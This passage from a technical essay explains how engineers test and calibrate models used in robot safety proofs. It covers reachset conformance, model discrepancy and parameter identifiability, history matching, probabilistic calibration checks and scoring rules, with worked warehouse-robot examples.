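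Engineers can usually settle the matter by testing the assumptions separately. They can compare the sensor with a more accurate instrument, survey the floor and repeat the stop elsewhere. They should not enlarge the error bound because the model failed. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 would make the 0.93 reading undecided, and no later reading of 0.92 or above would refute the model either. The proof by Roehm and colleagues that their counter-examples are genuine assumes a true bound on the measurement error, so engineers need to fix that bound before the test, using evidence about the instruments.

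A passed test deserves as much suspicion as a failed one, though it probably gets less. If a sensor reads 0.15 m/s² too high, brakes that decelerate at 0.9 m/s² will appear to pass comfortably at 1.05 m/s². If nobody can explain a failed test, the cautious course is to restrict the robot until somebody can, since wrongly trusting the model could injure someone.

### Widening the model until it fits

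When the model is at fault, the quickest fix is to widen the range of behavior it allows. If the weakest recorded deceleration is 0.93 m/s², the engineers can lower the model's minimum from 1 m/s² to 0.88 m/s², and every recorded stop fits again. The speed limit must then drop to about 1.92 m/s.

Roehm, Rausch and Althoff automated this kind of repair and applied it to an automated Volkswagen Passat belonging to the German Aerospace Center. The car drove four manoeuvres at 10 m/s: a single lane change, a double lane change, a faster double lane change and a slalom. It drove each one five times, for a total of 20 runs averaging 14 seconds and covering about 3 km in all. The researchers put the sensor error at 5 cm for position and half a degree for orientation.

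Their model combined simplified equations for a steered vehicle with the car's tracking controller. They added three adjustable widths, which let the model drift forwards, sideways and in its rate of turn. An optimiser then looked for the smallest widths at which the reachable sets contained all the readings. The resulting model left the car's position at any moment uncertain by at most 22 cm across the lane and 47 cm along it. The researchers judged this narrow enough to be useful, since an uncertainty of more than half a metre across the lane might put the car in the next one.

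The fit did not show where the errors came from, which is the Duhem problem again, inside the model. A larger sideways width allowed a smaller width for the rate of turn, and vice versa, so the same drives supported several explanations of the car's sideways drift.

Liu and Althoff were the first to adjust a model in this way for a real robot, in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots* (2018). Althoff later reported results for a six-joint Schunk arm, with many more repetitions than the car study. Each of 152 fixed sequences of motor torques was applied to the arm 15 times from the same starting state, giving 2,280 runs of up to five seconds. To contain all the runs, the model had to allow an unexplained torque at every joint. This torque was no more than about 1 newton-metre (Nm) in either direction at the sixth joint, but ranged from −2.3 to +7.2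 Nm at the second. The second interval is far from centred on zero, which suggests a steady error in the model as well as random variation. Widening the bounds allows for such an error but does not identify it.

The readings used for such a repair cannot also count as a test of the repaired model. The optimiser would have widened the car model to contain whatever the car had done, so the model could not have failed on those 20 runs, however wrong it was. The widths are still informative, because a less predictable car would have needed larger ones. But Roehm, Rausch and Althoff report no further drives on which the model could have failed, and they acknowledge that real use would require more measurements.

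Althoff gives an example of a better procedure using an electronic filter circuit. The data for fitting included constant inputs of 3 and 4 volts and sine waves at two frequencies. The fitted models were then checked against the real circuit with a constant 4.5 volts and a sine wave at a frequency between the first two. All the new readings fell inside the reachable sets. The 4.5-volt test is more convincing because it went beyond the range of the fitted inputs, but two signals are still a small number of tests.

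### What past trials say about the next one

Data used for fitting can still support a statement about how often the widened model will fail, given one strong assumption. Suppose the engineers record n stops and set the model's minimum at the weakest braking they saw. Assume that the trials, including the next one, are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the results is equally likely. The argument is then short:

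1. Consider the n recorded stops together with the next one, n + 1 in all.
2. One of them has the weakest braking. (A tie for weakest only helps the model.)
3. Since every order is equally likely, the weakest stop is as likely to be the last as to be any other.
4. The next stop is therefore weaker than all n before it with probability 1/(n + 1).

After 99 trials the chance is 1%. The result needs no assumption about how braking rates are distributed.

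But it covers only the next stop. By the same reasoning, the weakest of n + m stops is among the last m with probability m/(n + m). After 99 trials, the chance that at least one of the next 99 stops falls below the model's minimum is one half. To keep that chance to 1% over a thousand stops, the engineers would need 99,000 trials. A stop slightly below the minimum may still be harmless, but the proof does not cover it.

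The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 99 trials that the engineers might have recorded. If they saw only strong stops by luck, the true chance of a weaker one is higher. With n independent trials, the engineers can be at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that the chance of a weaker stop is no more than ε. For 99 trials, they can be 95% confident that the chance is no more than 3%.

Most models have more than one adjustable bound. *Scenario optimisation*, the theory of fitting a solution to randomly sampled constraints, extends the result to d bounds. The expected probability that the fitted model contains a new trial is at least

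1 − d/(n + 1)

The reason is much the same as before. Imagine fitting the model to all n + 1 trials. At most d of them hold the bounds in place, in the sense that removing one would change the fit. If the new trial is not among those d, the model fitted to the other n trials already contained it. By symmetry, the new trial is among them with probability at most d/(n + 1). Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff prove this for models whose bounds come from a linear programme with a unique solution, and they also give the general form of the confidence:

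1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With one bound this reduces to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula was tested on a simulated pendulum by refitting the model 2,400 times to fresh data. At 99% confidence, the formula allows about 24 of the fitted models to contain fewer new runs than guaranteed, and only 5 did. On recordings from a KUKA industrial arm, models fitted to 200 trials with seven bounds contained about 98% of new trials, compared with a guarantee of about 97% on average. Giving every source of uncertainty its own bound would have required at least 24 bounds and cut the guarantee to 88% or less. A more flexible model can follow the data more closely, but it needs more data for the same guarantee.

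For the automated car, three widths and 20 runs would give 1 − 3/21, or about 86%. Even that is generous, because the researchers picked the four manoeuvres rather than drawing them at random from ordinary driving, and their optimiser solved a harder kind of problem than the theorem covers. The car took about 28,000 readings, one every hundredth of a second, but these do not count as 28,000 trials because neighbouring readings in one run are nearly the same.

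The model's statistical guarantee depends on exchangeability between old and new trials. If someone has just mopped the floor, ninety-nine stops on a dry floor are no guide to the hundredth. Fitting new brake pads also breaks exchangeability. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues suggest that after such a change engineers should widen the bounds by judgement and collect new data, and they state that the model has no statistical guarantee in the meantime.

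The assumption also conflicts with the advice to test severely. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff point out that if engineers design trials to push the system hard, the bound applies to trials of that kind and not to ordinary use. A model widened to cover a week of stops on mopped floors and ramps is probably safer than one fitted to routine stops, but this method can't estimate what percentage of ordinary stops it would get wrong. The robot's engineers therefore need one set of stops chosen to break the model and a separate set sampled from ordinary working days to estimate how often it fails.

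## Wrong parameters versus wrong structure

Engineers who widen a model's bounds until the data fit may never learn whether its constants had the wrong values or its equations had the wrong form. Suppose the robot brakes at 0.9 m/s² in ten stops on a damp floor. Its brakes may achieve only 0.9 on any floor, or they may achieve 1.0 on a dry floor and 0.1 less on a damp one. Both explanations fit all ten stops. On a soaked floor, the first predicts 0.9 and the second predicts a lower value, perhaps 0.8, at which the robot needs 2.9 m to stop.

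### Giving the model's error its own term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced the equation that statisticians most often use to describe both errors:

y = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

Here y is a measurement, x describes the conditions of the test, such as speed or load, and m(x, θ) is the model's prediction with its adjustable constants set to θ. Choosing θ to match data is *parameter fitting*. The term e is measurement noise, and δ(x) is the *model discrepancy*, the difference between model and reality that remains at the true θ because the model's structure is wrong. Ordinary fitting leaves δ out and picks the θ that minimises the squared errors.

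Data alone cannot separate θ from δ. If r(x) is what the real system does, then for any θ, choosing δ(x) = r(x) − m(x, θ) makes the equation fit perfectly. O'Hagan (2016), in the lecture slides *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, points out that unlimited observations would reveal r(x) throughout the tested range but still leave θ undetermined. Statisticians say that θ is not *identifiable*. Kennedy and O'Hagan knew this from the start, and Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, quote their warning that it is dangerous to read fitted values as the true physical ones.

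That warning concerns *physical* parameters. The friction between a tyre and dry concrete, for example, has a true value whether or not anyone models it. *Tuning* parameters have no meaning outside the model, so their best value is the one that fits best.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Friction takes a growing share of the effort, so the real output is

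r(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The model m(x, β) = βx ignores friction and has a single parameter, β. The true β is 0.65, the slope of the real curve at x = 0, where friction has no effect.

O'Hagan's slides give the results of fitting β by ordinary least squares, with no δ, to simulated measurements spread evenly over three ranges of x. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Range of x tested | 11 tests | 91 tests | Unlimited tests |
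|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

The last column follows from a short formula. With unlimited, evenly spread tests, least squares gives

β = ∫ x r(x) dx / ∫ x² dx

which is an average of r(x)/x, the work obtained per unit of effort, with more weight on larger x. That ratio falls from 0.65 at x = 0 to 0.54 at x = 4 and 0.50 at x = 6. The fitted β therefore absorbs some of the friction, and it absorbs more when the tests use higher values of x.

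An engineer who kept testing would grow more certain of a wrong number. After 11 tests between 0.1 and 4, the true value lies three standard errors from the estimate, and after 91 tests it lies more than six away. At x = 6, the limiting fit from that range predicts 0.565 × 6 = 3.39, but the machine delivers 3.0. A plot of the data might not reveal the problem either, since O'Hagan notes that it takes many measurements to see any bend in the real curve.

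### What a discrepancy term repairs

Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown function and give it a *Gaussian process* prior. A prior is a probability distribution that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. This one is a distribution over possible curves for δ, which tend to have similar values at neighbouring x. The analyst then uses the data to update the distributions of θ and δ together.

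O'Hagan adds such a δ, with an average of zero, to the simple machine's model and uses only data from x between 0 and 4. Predictions inside that range, such as at x = 1.5, become accurate and improve with more data, because δ corrects the straight line's errors. The distribution for β becomes much wider and no longer tightens around a wrong number, but it still misses 0.65. At x = 6, more data do not help. O'Hagan rates the prediction there as "OK" and warns that predictions get worse for larger x. Far from the data, δ returns to its assumed average of zero, so the prediction reduces to βx with the wrong β.

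The prior must determine β if the data do not. Sung and Tuo describe a mathematical result that, for a simplified version of the method, the most probable θ approaches the value with the smallest discrepancy as data accumulate. The prior for δ determines how that discrepancy is measured, so a different prior would lead to a different θ. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior's influence on θ can persist no matter how much data is collected.

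A better prior on δ can therefore correct the estimate of β. O'Hagan required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and δ to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, because friction losses start at zero and grow with effort. The condition on the slope at zero matters most. That slope is r′(0) − β, so setting it to zero forces β to equal r′(0), which is 0.65. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that they recovered the true value only with realistic priors of this kind.

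Extrapolation also requires knowing how δ behaves where there are no data. The true β alone is not enough. At x = 6 it predicts 0.65 × 6 = 3.9, which is further from the real 3.0 than the 3.39 from the wrong β, because the wrong β partly accounted for friction.

### Different assumptions give different parameters

*Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration* (2026) states the general rule that modelers must place strong constraints on either the parameters or the discrepancy in advance, preferably on the parameters. Statisticians have proposed many ways of doing this, which differ mainly in the assumption they add.

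*L2 calibration*, which Tuo and Wu proposed in 2015, avoids the problem by redefining the target. It takes the "true" θ to be the one that brings the model closest to reality over the tested range:

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ (r(x) − m(x, θ))² dx

The analyst estimates r(x) by fitting a smooth curve to the data, without using the model, then finds the θ that brings the model's predictions closest to that curve. This θ is identifiable, but for the simple machine it is 0.565 on one range and 0.529 on another, so it cannot be a physical property of the machine. In a toy example from Sung and Tuo, L2 calibration comes closer to the true parameter than Kennedy and O'Hagan's method does, but the true parameter there is defined as the θ that L2 calibration estimates.

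Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, keeps the Gaussian process but restricts it, so that δ cannot imitate the effect of a change in θ. Formally, δ must be orthogonal to the model's gradient:

∫ (∂m/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

In the simple machine, ∂m/∂β is x. Substituting δ(x) = r(x) − βx gives ∫ x (r(x) − βx) dx = 0. Solving for β gives the least-squares formula again, so the orthogonal prior leads to the same 0.565. It also provides a probability distribution for β and δ, which L2 calibration does not do directly.

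Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, regard the L2 definition as perfect for tuning parameters but want the physical value. They split the total discrepancy at any θ into two parts:

δ(x, θ) = δ₀(x) + b(x)(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the true value. The *intrinsic* discrepancy δ₀ comes from the model's simplifications, and the second part comes from using a wrong θ. Only δ₀ remains when θ = θ₀. For the simple machine, δ₀(x) is r(x) − 0.65x and b(x) is −x. The split is still not unique, because a different θ₀ with a suitably altered δ₀ gives the same total. Li and Xiong prove that it becomes unique once the analyst fixes in advance one average of δ₀ for each parameter. For a falling ball, they choose a positive value because they know air resistance will slow the ball. Without such knowledge, they suggest zero.

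The table shows what each assumption implies for the simple machine, given unlimited tests spread evenly from 0.1 to 4.

| Assumption about the discrepancy | Fitted β |
|---|---|
| There is none (ordinary least squares) | 0.565 |
| Its total square is as small as possible (L2 calibration) | 0.565 |
| It is orthogonal to the model's gradient | 0.565 |
| Its intrinsic part averages zero | 0.57 |
| Its intrinsic part averages −0.155, which is correct | 0.65 |
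| It is zero, with zero slope, at x = 0 | 0.65, given enough tests near zero |

To get 0.65 from the decomposition, an engineer would already have to know that the work lost to friction averages 0.155 units. A guess of 0.1 would give 0.62.

Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, constrain the parameters instead. They let each parameter vary with the test conditions, under a strong prior that keeps it close to a best estimate. Only what these corrections cannot explain goes into δ. This seems sensible when handbooks or separate experiments supply a good estimate, but risky when the estimate is a guess.

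Measuring more than one output can also help. The robot's engineers could record the torque at the brakes as well as the stopping distance. A long stop at full torque would point to the floor, while low torque would point to the brakes. Van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, found in simulated experiments that additional outputs constrained the parameters in complementary ways. Giving each output its own noise level made the results less overconfident but did not necessarily locate the parameters better.

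### Ruling out values instead of estimating them

*History matching* does not look for a best θ. It discards the values that cannot explain the data and keeps the rest. For one measurement and a model that is quick to run, the test is

I(θ) = (y − m(x, θ))² / (σₑ² + σ_δ²)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_δ that of the discrepancy. The analyst discards θ if I(θ) exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 9, this means discarding any θ whose prediction misses the measurement by more than three combined standard deviations.

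Suppose the simple machine delivers 2.17 at x = 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the analyst ignores discrepancy, only values of β from about 0.50 to 0.58 are kept, which excludes the true value, 0.65. Allowing a σ_δ of 0.2 widens the range to 0.39 to 0.70, which is much less precise but includes the true value. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) lists this kind of wrongful exclusion among the consequences of ignoring discrepancy, along with overconfident predictions.

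One clear advantage of history matching over estimation is that it can rule out every value of β, whereas least squares always returns one. With σ_δ at zero, a second reading of 3.0 at x = 6 narrows the range to roughly 0.50 to 0.53, which gives no sign of a problem. But a third reading of 4.33 at x = 10 allows only 0.42 to 0.45. No β fits all three readings, so either the straight line is wrong or the noise is larger than the engineers thought.

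The result depends heavily on σ_δ, and Goldstein and colleagues propose a way to estimate part of it. They call a discrepancy *internal* if experiments on the simulator can measure it. For the robot, engineers could let the friction vary during a stop, add small random noise at each time step, or solve the equations on a finer grid. Running the simulator many times with such changes shows how far its simplifications could shift the stopping distance. All other discrepancy is *external*, and the engineers have to estimate it by judgement. It includes the effects of physics that nobody thought to model, which for the robot might be water.

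Gardner (2020) applied history matching to structural dynamics, then used a Gaussian process to infer the shape of the discrepancy. Knowing that shape could help engineers identify physics missing from the model. For example, a shortfall that grows with effort suggests friction.

### Predicting hot mirrors from cooler ones

Li and Xiong's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (November 2026) reports unusually good extrapolation from a fitted model. It adds a third term to the 2022 decomposition, which assumes that the discrepancy changes linearly as θ moves away from θ₀. The new term allows for curvature.

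Li and Xiong applied it to the mirrors in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to make advanced computer chips. Heat makes the mirrors' many thin layers diffuse into each other, so the mirrors reflect less light. Tests at high temperatures are expensive and can damage the samples. The model has two unknown constants, one for how strongly a barrier layer blocks diffusion and one for how sensitive diffusion is to heat. Li and Xiong had 100 measurements at temperatures from 250 to 500 degrees. They fitted each method to the measurements at 400 degrees or below and predicted the rest.

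| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Hot measurements inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal prior | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian version of L2 calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Decomposition without the new term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Decomposition with the new term | 0.011 | 100% |

The errors are root mean squares, on a scale where the model's reflectance starts at 0.68. The new method's error was less than half that of the next best. The two methods with the worst intervals both produced narrow, stable distributions for the constants. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method produced very flat distributions, a sign that it had hardly identified the constants. Yet its intervals contained nearly all the hot measurements. A narrow distribution for θ is therefore poor evidence that predictions will hold under new conditions.

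Li and Xiong needed three assumptions to extrapolate. The first two are that the intrinsic discrepancy and the new term each average zero between 250 and 375 degrees, and also between 375 and 400. The third is that the intrinsic discrepancy varies smoothly and tends towards zero away from the data, which amounts to assuming that the mirrors do not begin to degrade in some new way above 400 degrees. They say the model leaves out abrupt structural changes caused by the release of stress. If such a change began at 450 degrees, the data up to 400 would not show it. The simple machine would also violate the third assumption, because its intrinsic discrepancy keeps growing beyond the tested range.

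The mirrors provide only one dataset, which the researchers altered for confidentiality, and nobody can observe the true constants. In simulations, where the true values are known, the new method's squared errors were usually less than a tenth of the older decomposition's. But every simulation placed the true value exactly in the middle of the range the researchers allowed in advance, so a method biased towards the middle would also have scored well. The method looks promising for choosing which hot tests to run, but it is too early to replace those tests with it.

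### What a proof can safely assume

A verifier that is given a confident interval for θ but no model discrepancy can prove false statements. After 91 tests at x between 0.1 and 4, the interval three standard errors either side of the estimate puts the simple machine's β between 0.535 and 0.607. From that interval, the verifier can prove that the machine delivers at least 3.2 at x = 6, but the real machine delivers 3.0.

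The same can happen within the tested range. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The model has the right general shape, a rise followed by a fall, but the wrong equation for the cooling. When fitted to 91 readings that span the peak, it predicts a highest temperature of 11.85, with a standard error of 0.08. The real peak is 12.17. If the safety limit were 12.1, the predicted peak would be three standard errors below the limit, but the real peak would exceed it.

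A safer model combines a set Θ of parameter values with an additive disturbance d of size at most D:

y ∈ { m(x, θ) + d : θ ∈ Θ, |d| ≤ D }

Such a model is sound if, at each x in the operating regime, some θ in Θ, not necessarily the true one, brings the prediction within D of reality. For the simple machine, a D of 0.1 is enough at every x from 0 to 4 when β is fixed at the best-fitting value of 0.565, but D would have to be 0.43 with the true value of 0.65. The best-fitting parameter is therefore more useful than the true one for a proof about outputs within the tested range.

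Neither bound holds beyond that range. At x = 6, the error is 0.39 with the fitted value, nearly four times the allowance of 0.1, and 0.9 with the true value. The widths that Roehm and colleagues fitted to the automated car are disturbance bounds of this kind, so they may not hold for manoeuvres unlike the ones the car drove.

Some methods allow for discrepancy when finding the set of acceptable parameter values. *Bound-to-bound data collaboration* starts from an upper and a lower bound on each measurement and finds the parameter values that satisfy all of them. *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (2019) adds a discrepancy function to those constraints and tries the method on a mass on a spring and on a combustion system. Sung and Tuo describe a related statistical method that Plumlee published in 2019. It keeps every θ for which some discrepancy below a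 stated size would explain the data to within the noise. The method guarantees how often the set will contain the best-fitting θ, but only if the real discrepancy is below that size, which the analyst has to assume.

Physical knowledge can sometimes bound the discrepancy where nobody has tested. Friction only reduces the simple machine's output, so the machine can never deliver more than 0.65x, and a proof that it delivers at most 3.9 at x = 6 is sound without any test there. No similar argument gives a minimum output. The robot's proof needs a minimum braking rate, but water, oil and wear all weaken the brakes. Its engineers therefore have to measure that rate on the slickest floor they intend to allow, write the limit into the proof as a premise, and keep the robot off slicker floors.

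## Whether a model's probabilities match what happens

The robot's engineers can keep it off slick floors, but they cannot keep people out of the aisles, so the model has to include a probability that someone will be there. Suppose that probability is 10% for each crossing, and people block 130 of the next 1,000 crossings. If the 10% is right and crossings are independent, the number blocked should average 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. The observed count is about 3.2 standard deviations above that average, and a count at least that high would occur by chance only about once in a thousand sets of 1,000 crossings.

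*Probability calibration* is agreement between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies. It differs from parameter fitting, although statisticians often call both "calibration". Fitting chooses the model's constants, while a calibration check compares the finished model's probabilities with new outcomes. If the engineers change the 10% to 13% because of these crossings, they have fitted a parameter and need new crossings to check the 13%.

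The conclusion also depends on whether the crossings are independent. If the robot crosses in batches of four, and a group of people blocks either all four crossings or none, the standard deviation doubles to 19. A count of 130 is then only 1.6 standard deviations too high, so the 10% may be right.

### Checking predictions one at a time

A useful model gives different probabilities at different times, perhaps 3% at night and 40% at a shift change. To check these, engineers can draw a *reliability diagram*. They group the crossings by the probability the model gave, then plot how often people blocked the aisle in each group against that probability. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. If people block 9% of the crossings to which the model gave 5%, that point lies above the diagonal, and the model's probability is too low.

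Stopping distance is a quantity, so the model gives a whole distribution for it. Let F(x) be the probability it gives to stopping within x metres. The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, is the value of F at the distance the robot actually needed:

p = F(x)

If the model gave an 80% chance of stopping within 2.3 m and the robot stopped at exactly 2.3 m, then p = 0.8. When the model is right, p falls below 0.8 in 80% of stops, below 0.3 in 30%, and so on, so a histogram of many such values is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe what other shapes suggest:

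- A U shape often means that the model's distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in their tails.
- A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide.
- A slope from one side to the other means that the predictions are biased in one direction.

For the robot, the right-hand end matters most, because an excess of values near 1 means that the robot often needs more room than the model predicted was likely.

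*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, points out that a U shape can mislead, because it can also come from a bias that varies with the conditions. A model that predicts stopping distances 20 cm too long on dry floors and 20 cm too short on wet ones could produce a U. Widening its distributions would flatten the histogram without correcting either error.

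Intervals also need checking at more than one probability level. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States, using 5,136 forecasts from each. One standard method's 90% intervals contained 90.4% of the observed speeds, very close to the intended share. But its 50% intervals contained 55.6%, so its distributions were too wide in the middle.

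### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and its outcome into a single penalty, so that engineers can rank competing models by their average. The rule is *proper* if nobody can lower the expected penalty by giving a distribution other than the true one. Two proper rules are common. The *logarithmic score* is

LogS = −log f(x)

where f(x) is the probability, or probability density, that the model gave to the outcome x. The *continuous ranked probability score* is

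CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. It also equals E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, which helps when a model can only produce samples. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity itself, and for a forecast of a single value it is just the size of the error.

The choice between them matters a lot for rare dangers. Suppose again that the robot needs 2.4 m to stop on a dry floor and 2.9 m on a wet one, and that one stop in a hundred is wet. Model A always predicts 2.4 m. Model B correctly predicts a 99% chance of 2.4 m and a 1% chance of 2.9 m.

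| | Model A (ignores water) | Model B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 5.00 mm | 4.95 mm |
| Average logarithmic score | infinite | 0.056 |

The correct model's CRPS is better by a twentieth of a millimetre, and model A would score better over a hundred stops that happened to include no wet floor. The logarithmic score gives model A an infinite penalty at the first wet stop, because A assigned that outcome zero probability. Gneiting and colleagues describe the logarithmic score as lacking robustness, but in a safety test its sensitivity to a single outcome seems more an advantage than a flaw, provided the engineers have ruled out a faulty reading.

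Engineers cannot tell from a score whether a model is good enough, because in practice they do not know the lowest achievable score. Even the correct model has a penalty above zero here, because nobody can predict which stops will be wet.

### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation to show how little a flat histogram proves. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four imaginary forecasters predicted the outcome:

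- The *ideal* forecaster knows μ and gives the correct distribution.
- The *climatological* forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The *unfocused* forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random.
- *Hamill's* forecaster hands each forecast to one of three students at random. One centres the distribution half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third centres it correctly but makes its standard deviation 30% too large.

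| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Average width of those intervals | LogS | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms are nearly flat, even though every one of Hamill's forecasts is wrong. When the student who aims too low makes the forecast, the outcome exceeds the forecast's 95th percentile 12.6% of the time instead of 5%. With either of the other students, it does so 1.6% of the time. The average is 5.3% because the errors nearly cancel. If the specification allowed a risk of at most 5%, a third of the forecasts would understate a risk that was two and a half times the limit.

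The widths in the table measure *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough because a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. The climatological forecaster's probabilities are correct on average, but they are the same every time, so they cannot help anyone decide when to slow down.

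The same cancelling could happen in the warehouse. Suppose a quarter of crossings fall at shift changes, when people block 25% of them, and people block 5% of the rest. A model that gives 10% every time is right overall, so its reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal. But a proof that relies on the 10% understates the chance that someone blocks a crossing at a shift change by a factor of 2.5.

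Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, work out which kinds of calibration imply which others. The strongest kind that refers only to forecasts and outcomes is *auto-calibration*:

P(Y ∈ B | F) = F(B) for every set B of outcomes

A model's probabilities match what happens if, for every distribution F it gives, the outcomes Y on the occasions when it gave F follow F. A reliability diagram can check this for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity such as stopping distance, Resin and colleagues consider the check very difficult, if not impossible, because a model may hardly ever give the same distribution twice. Engineers therefore use weaker checks, such as the PIT histogram, but a badly wrong model can pass them.

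*Confidence calibration*, one of the weaker checks, is popular for machine-learning classifiers. It tests only whether the model's top choice is right as often as its probability implies. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecast gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while their true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecast passes because its top choice is right 40% of the time. If the classes were "clear aisle", "person" and "pallet", the model would pass despite giving "person" a 30% probability when a person is present 50% of the time.

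Even a test of auto-calibration would not reveal the flaw in the model that always gives 10%, because its forecast does not depend on the hour of the day. The engineers have to check calibration separately under conditions they can recognise beforehand, such as the hour, the floor and the load. Computer scientists call a general form of this requirement *multicalibration*.

Each division leaves less data in each group. Four periods of the day, three loads and two kinds of floor make 24 groups, so 1,000 crossings give about 42 in each. If the true rate is 10%, the observed frequency in one group has a standard deviation of nearly five percentage points, so a true rate of 18% could easily go unnoticed. With 24 tests at the usual 5% level, about one group would also fail by chance. Engineers should therefore choose the groups based on where an error could hurt someone, and do so before looking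 at the results.

### From single predictions to whole histories

Safety claims usually concern combinations of events. Suppose the robot has two brakes, either of which can stop it, and each fails in 1% of stops. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of stops. If every failure comes from a shared power supply, both fail in 1% of stops. Each brake fails equally often in both cases, so data on each brake alone cannot distinguish them, however much is collected.

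Engineers need records of both brakes during the same stops. Ten thousand such stops would contain about one joint failure if the brakes fail independently and about a hundred if they always fail together. Partial dependence is harder to detect. If the shared supply causes only a tenth of each brake's failures, the joint probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the independent figure, but a thousand stops would have about a one-in-three chance of containing no joint failure.

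Events can depend on each other over time as well. Suppose a model correctly puts the share of wet stops at 1% but treats each stop as independent. It gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ that a given three stops in a row are all wet. If a mopped floor stays wet for twenty stops, the true probability is about 9 × 10⁻³, or 9,000 times as high. This error would matter if the brakes lost their grip only after several wet stops.

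The probability of a whole history is a product of one-step probabilities:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

One-step predictions are therefore enough if each is right *given everything that has happened so far*. The earlier guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ needed the same condition, since ε had to limit the model's error after every possible history. Being right on average over all steps is a much weaker condition. Engineers can't check the stronger condition for every history, because most histories never occur twice.

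The PIT values can reveal some of the dependence. If a model's one-step-ahead probabilities are correct, these values are independent of one another as well as evenly distributed. Gneiting and colleagues check for independence by plotting the correlation between each value and later ones. In the wet-floor example, values near 1 would come in runs, even if the histogram as a whole were flat. The test that Araujo and colleagues used on their vehicle platoon would not reveal such runs, because it compares the distributions of outputs at each moment separately.

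A more direct method is to compare complete histories:

1. Choose a statistic that bears on the safety claim, such as the longest run of wet stops in a week.
2. Use the model to simulate many weeks, and compute the statistic for each.
3. Compute the same statistic for a real week, and find its rank among the simulated ones.
4. Repeat this for many real weeks. If the model is right, the ranks are evenly distributed.

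In a *posterior predictive check*, the engineers also draw new values of the model's constants for each simulation from the distribution estimated during fitting, so that the simulated weeks reflect uncertainty about those constants. The check is easier to pass if it reuses the weeks the model was fitted to. The result also depends on the statistic chosen, since a model that matches the total number of wet stops may still get their longest run wrong.

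### Two decades of testing earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have used such checks on a large scale. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), a worldwide community of scientists, tests models that give probabilities of earthquakes. Its main tests are *prospective*. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) explains that this means they use only data gathered after the modellers have submitted their model.

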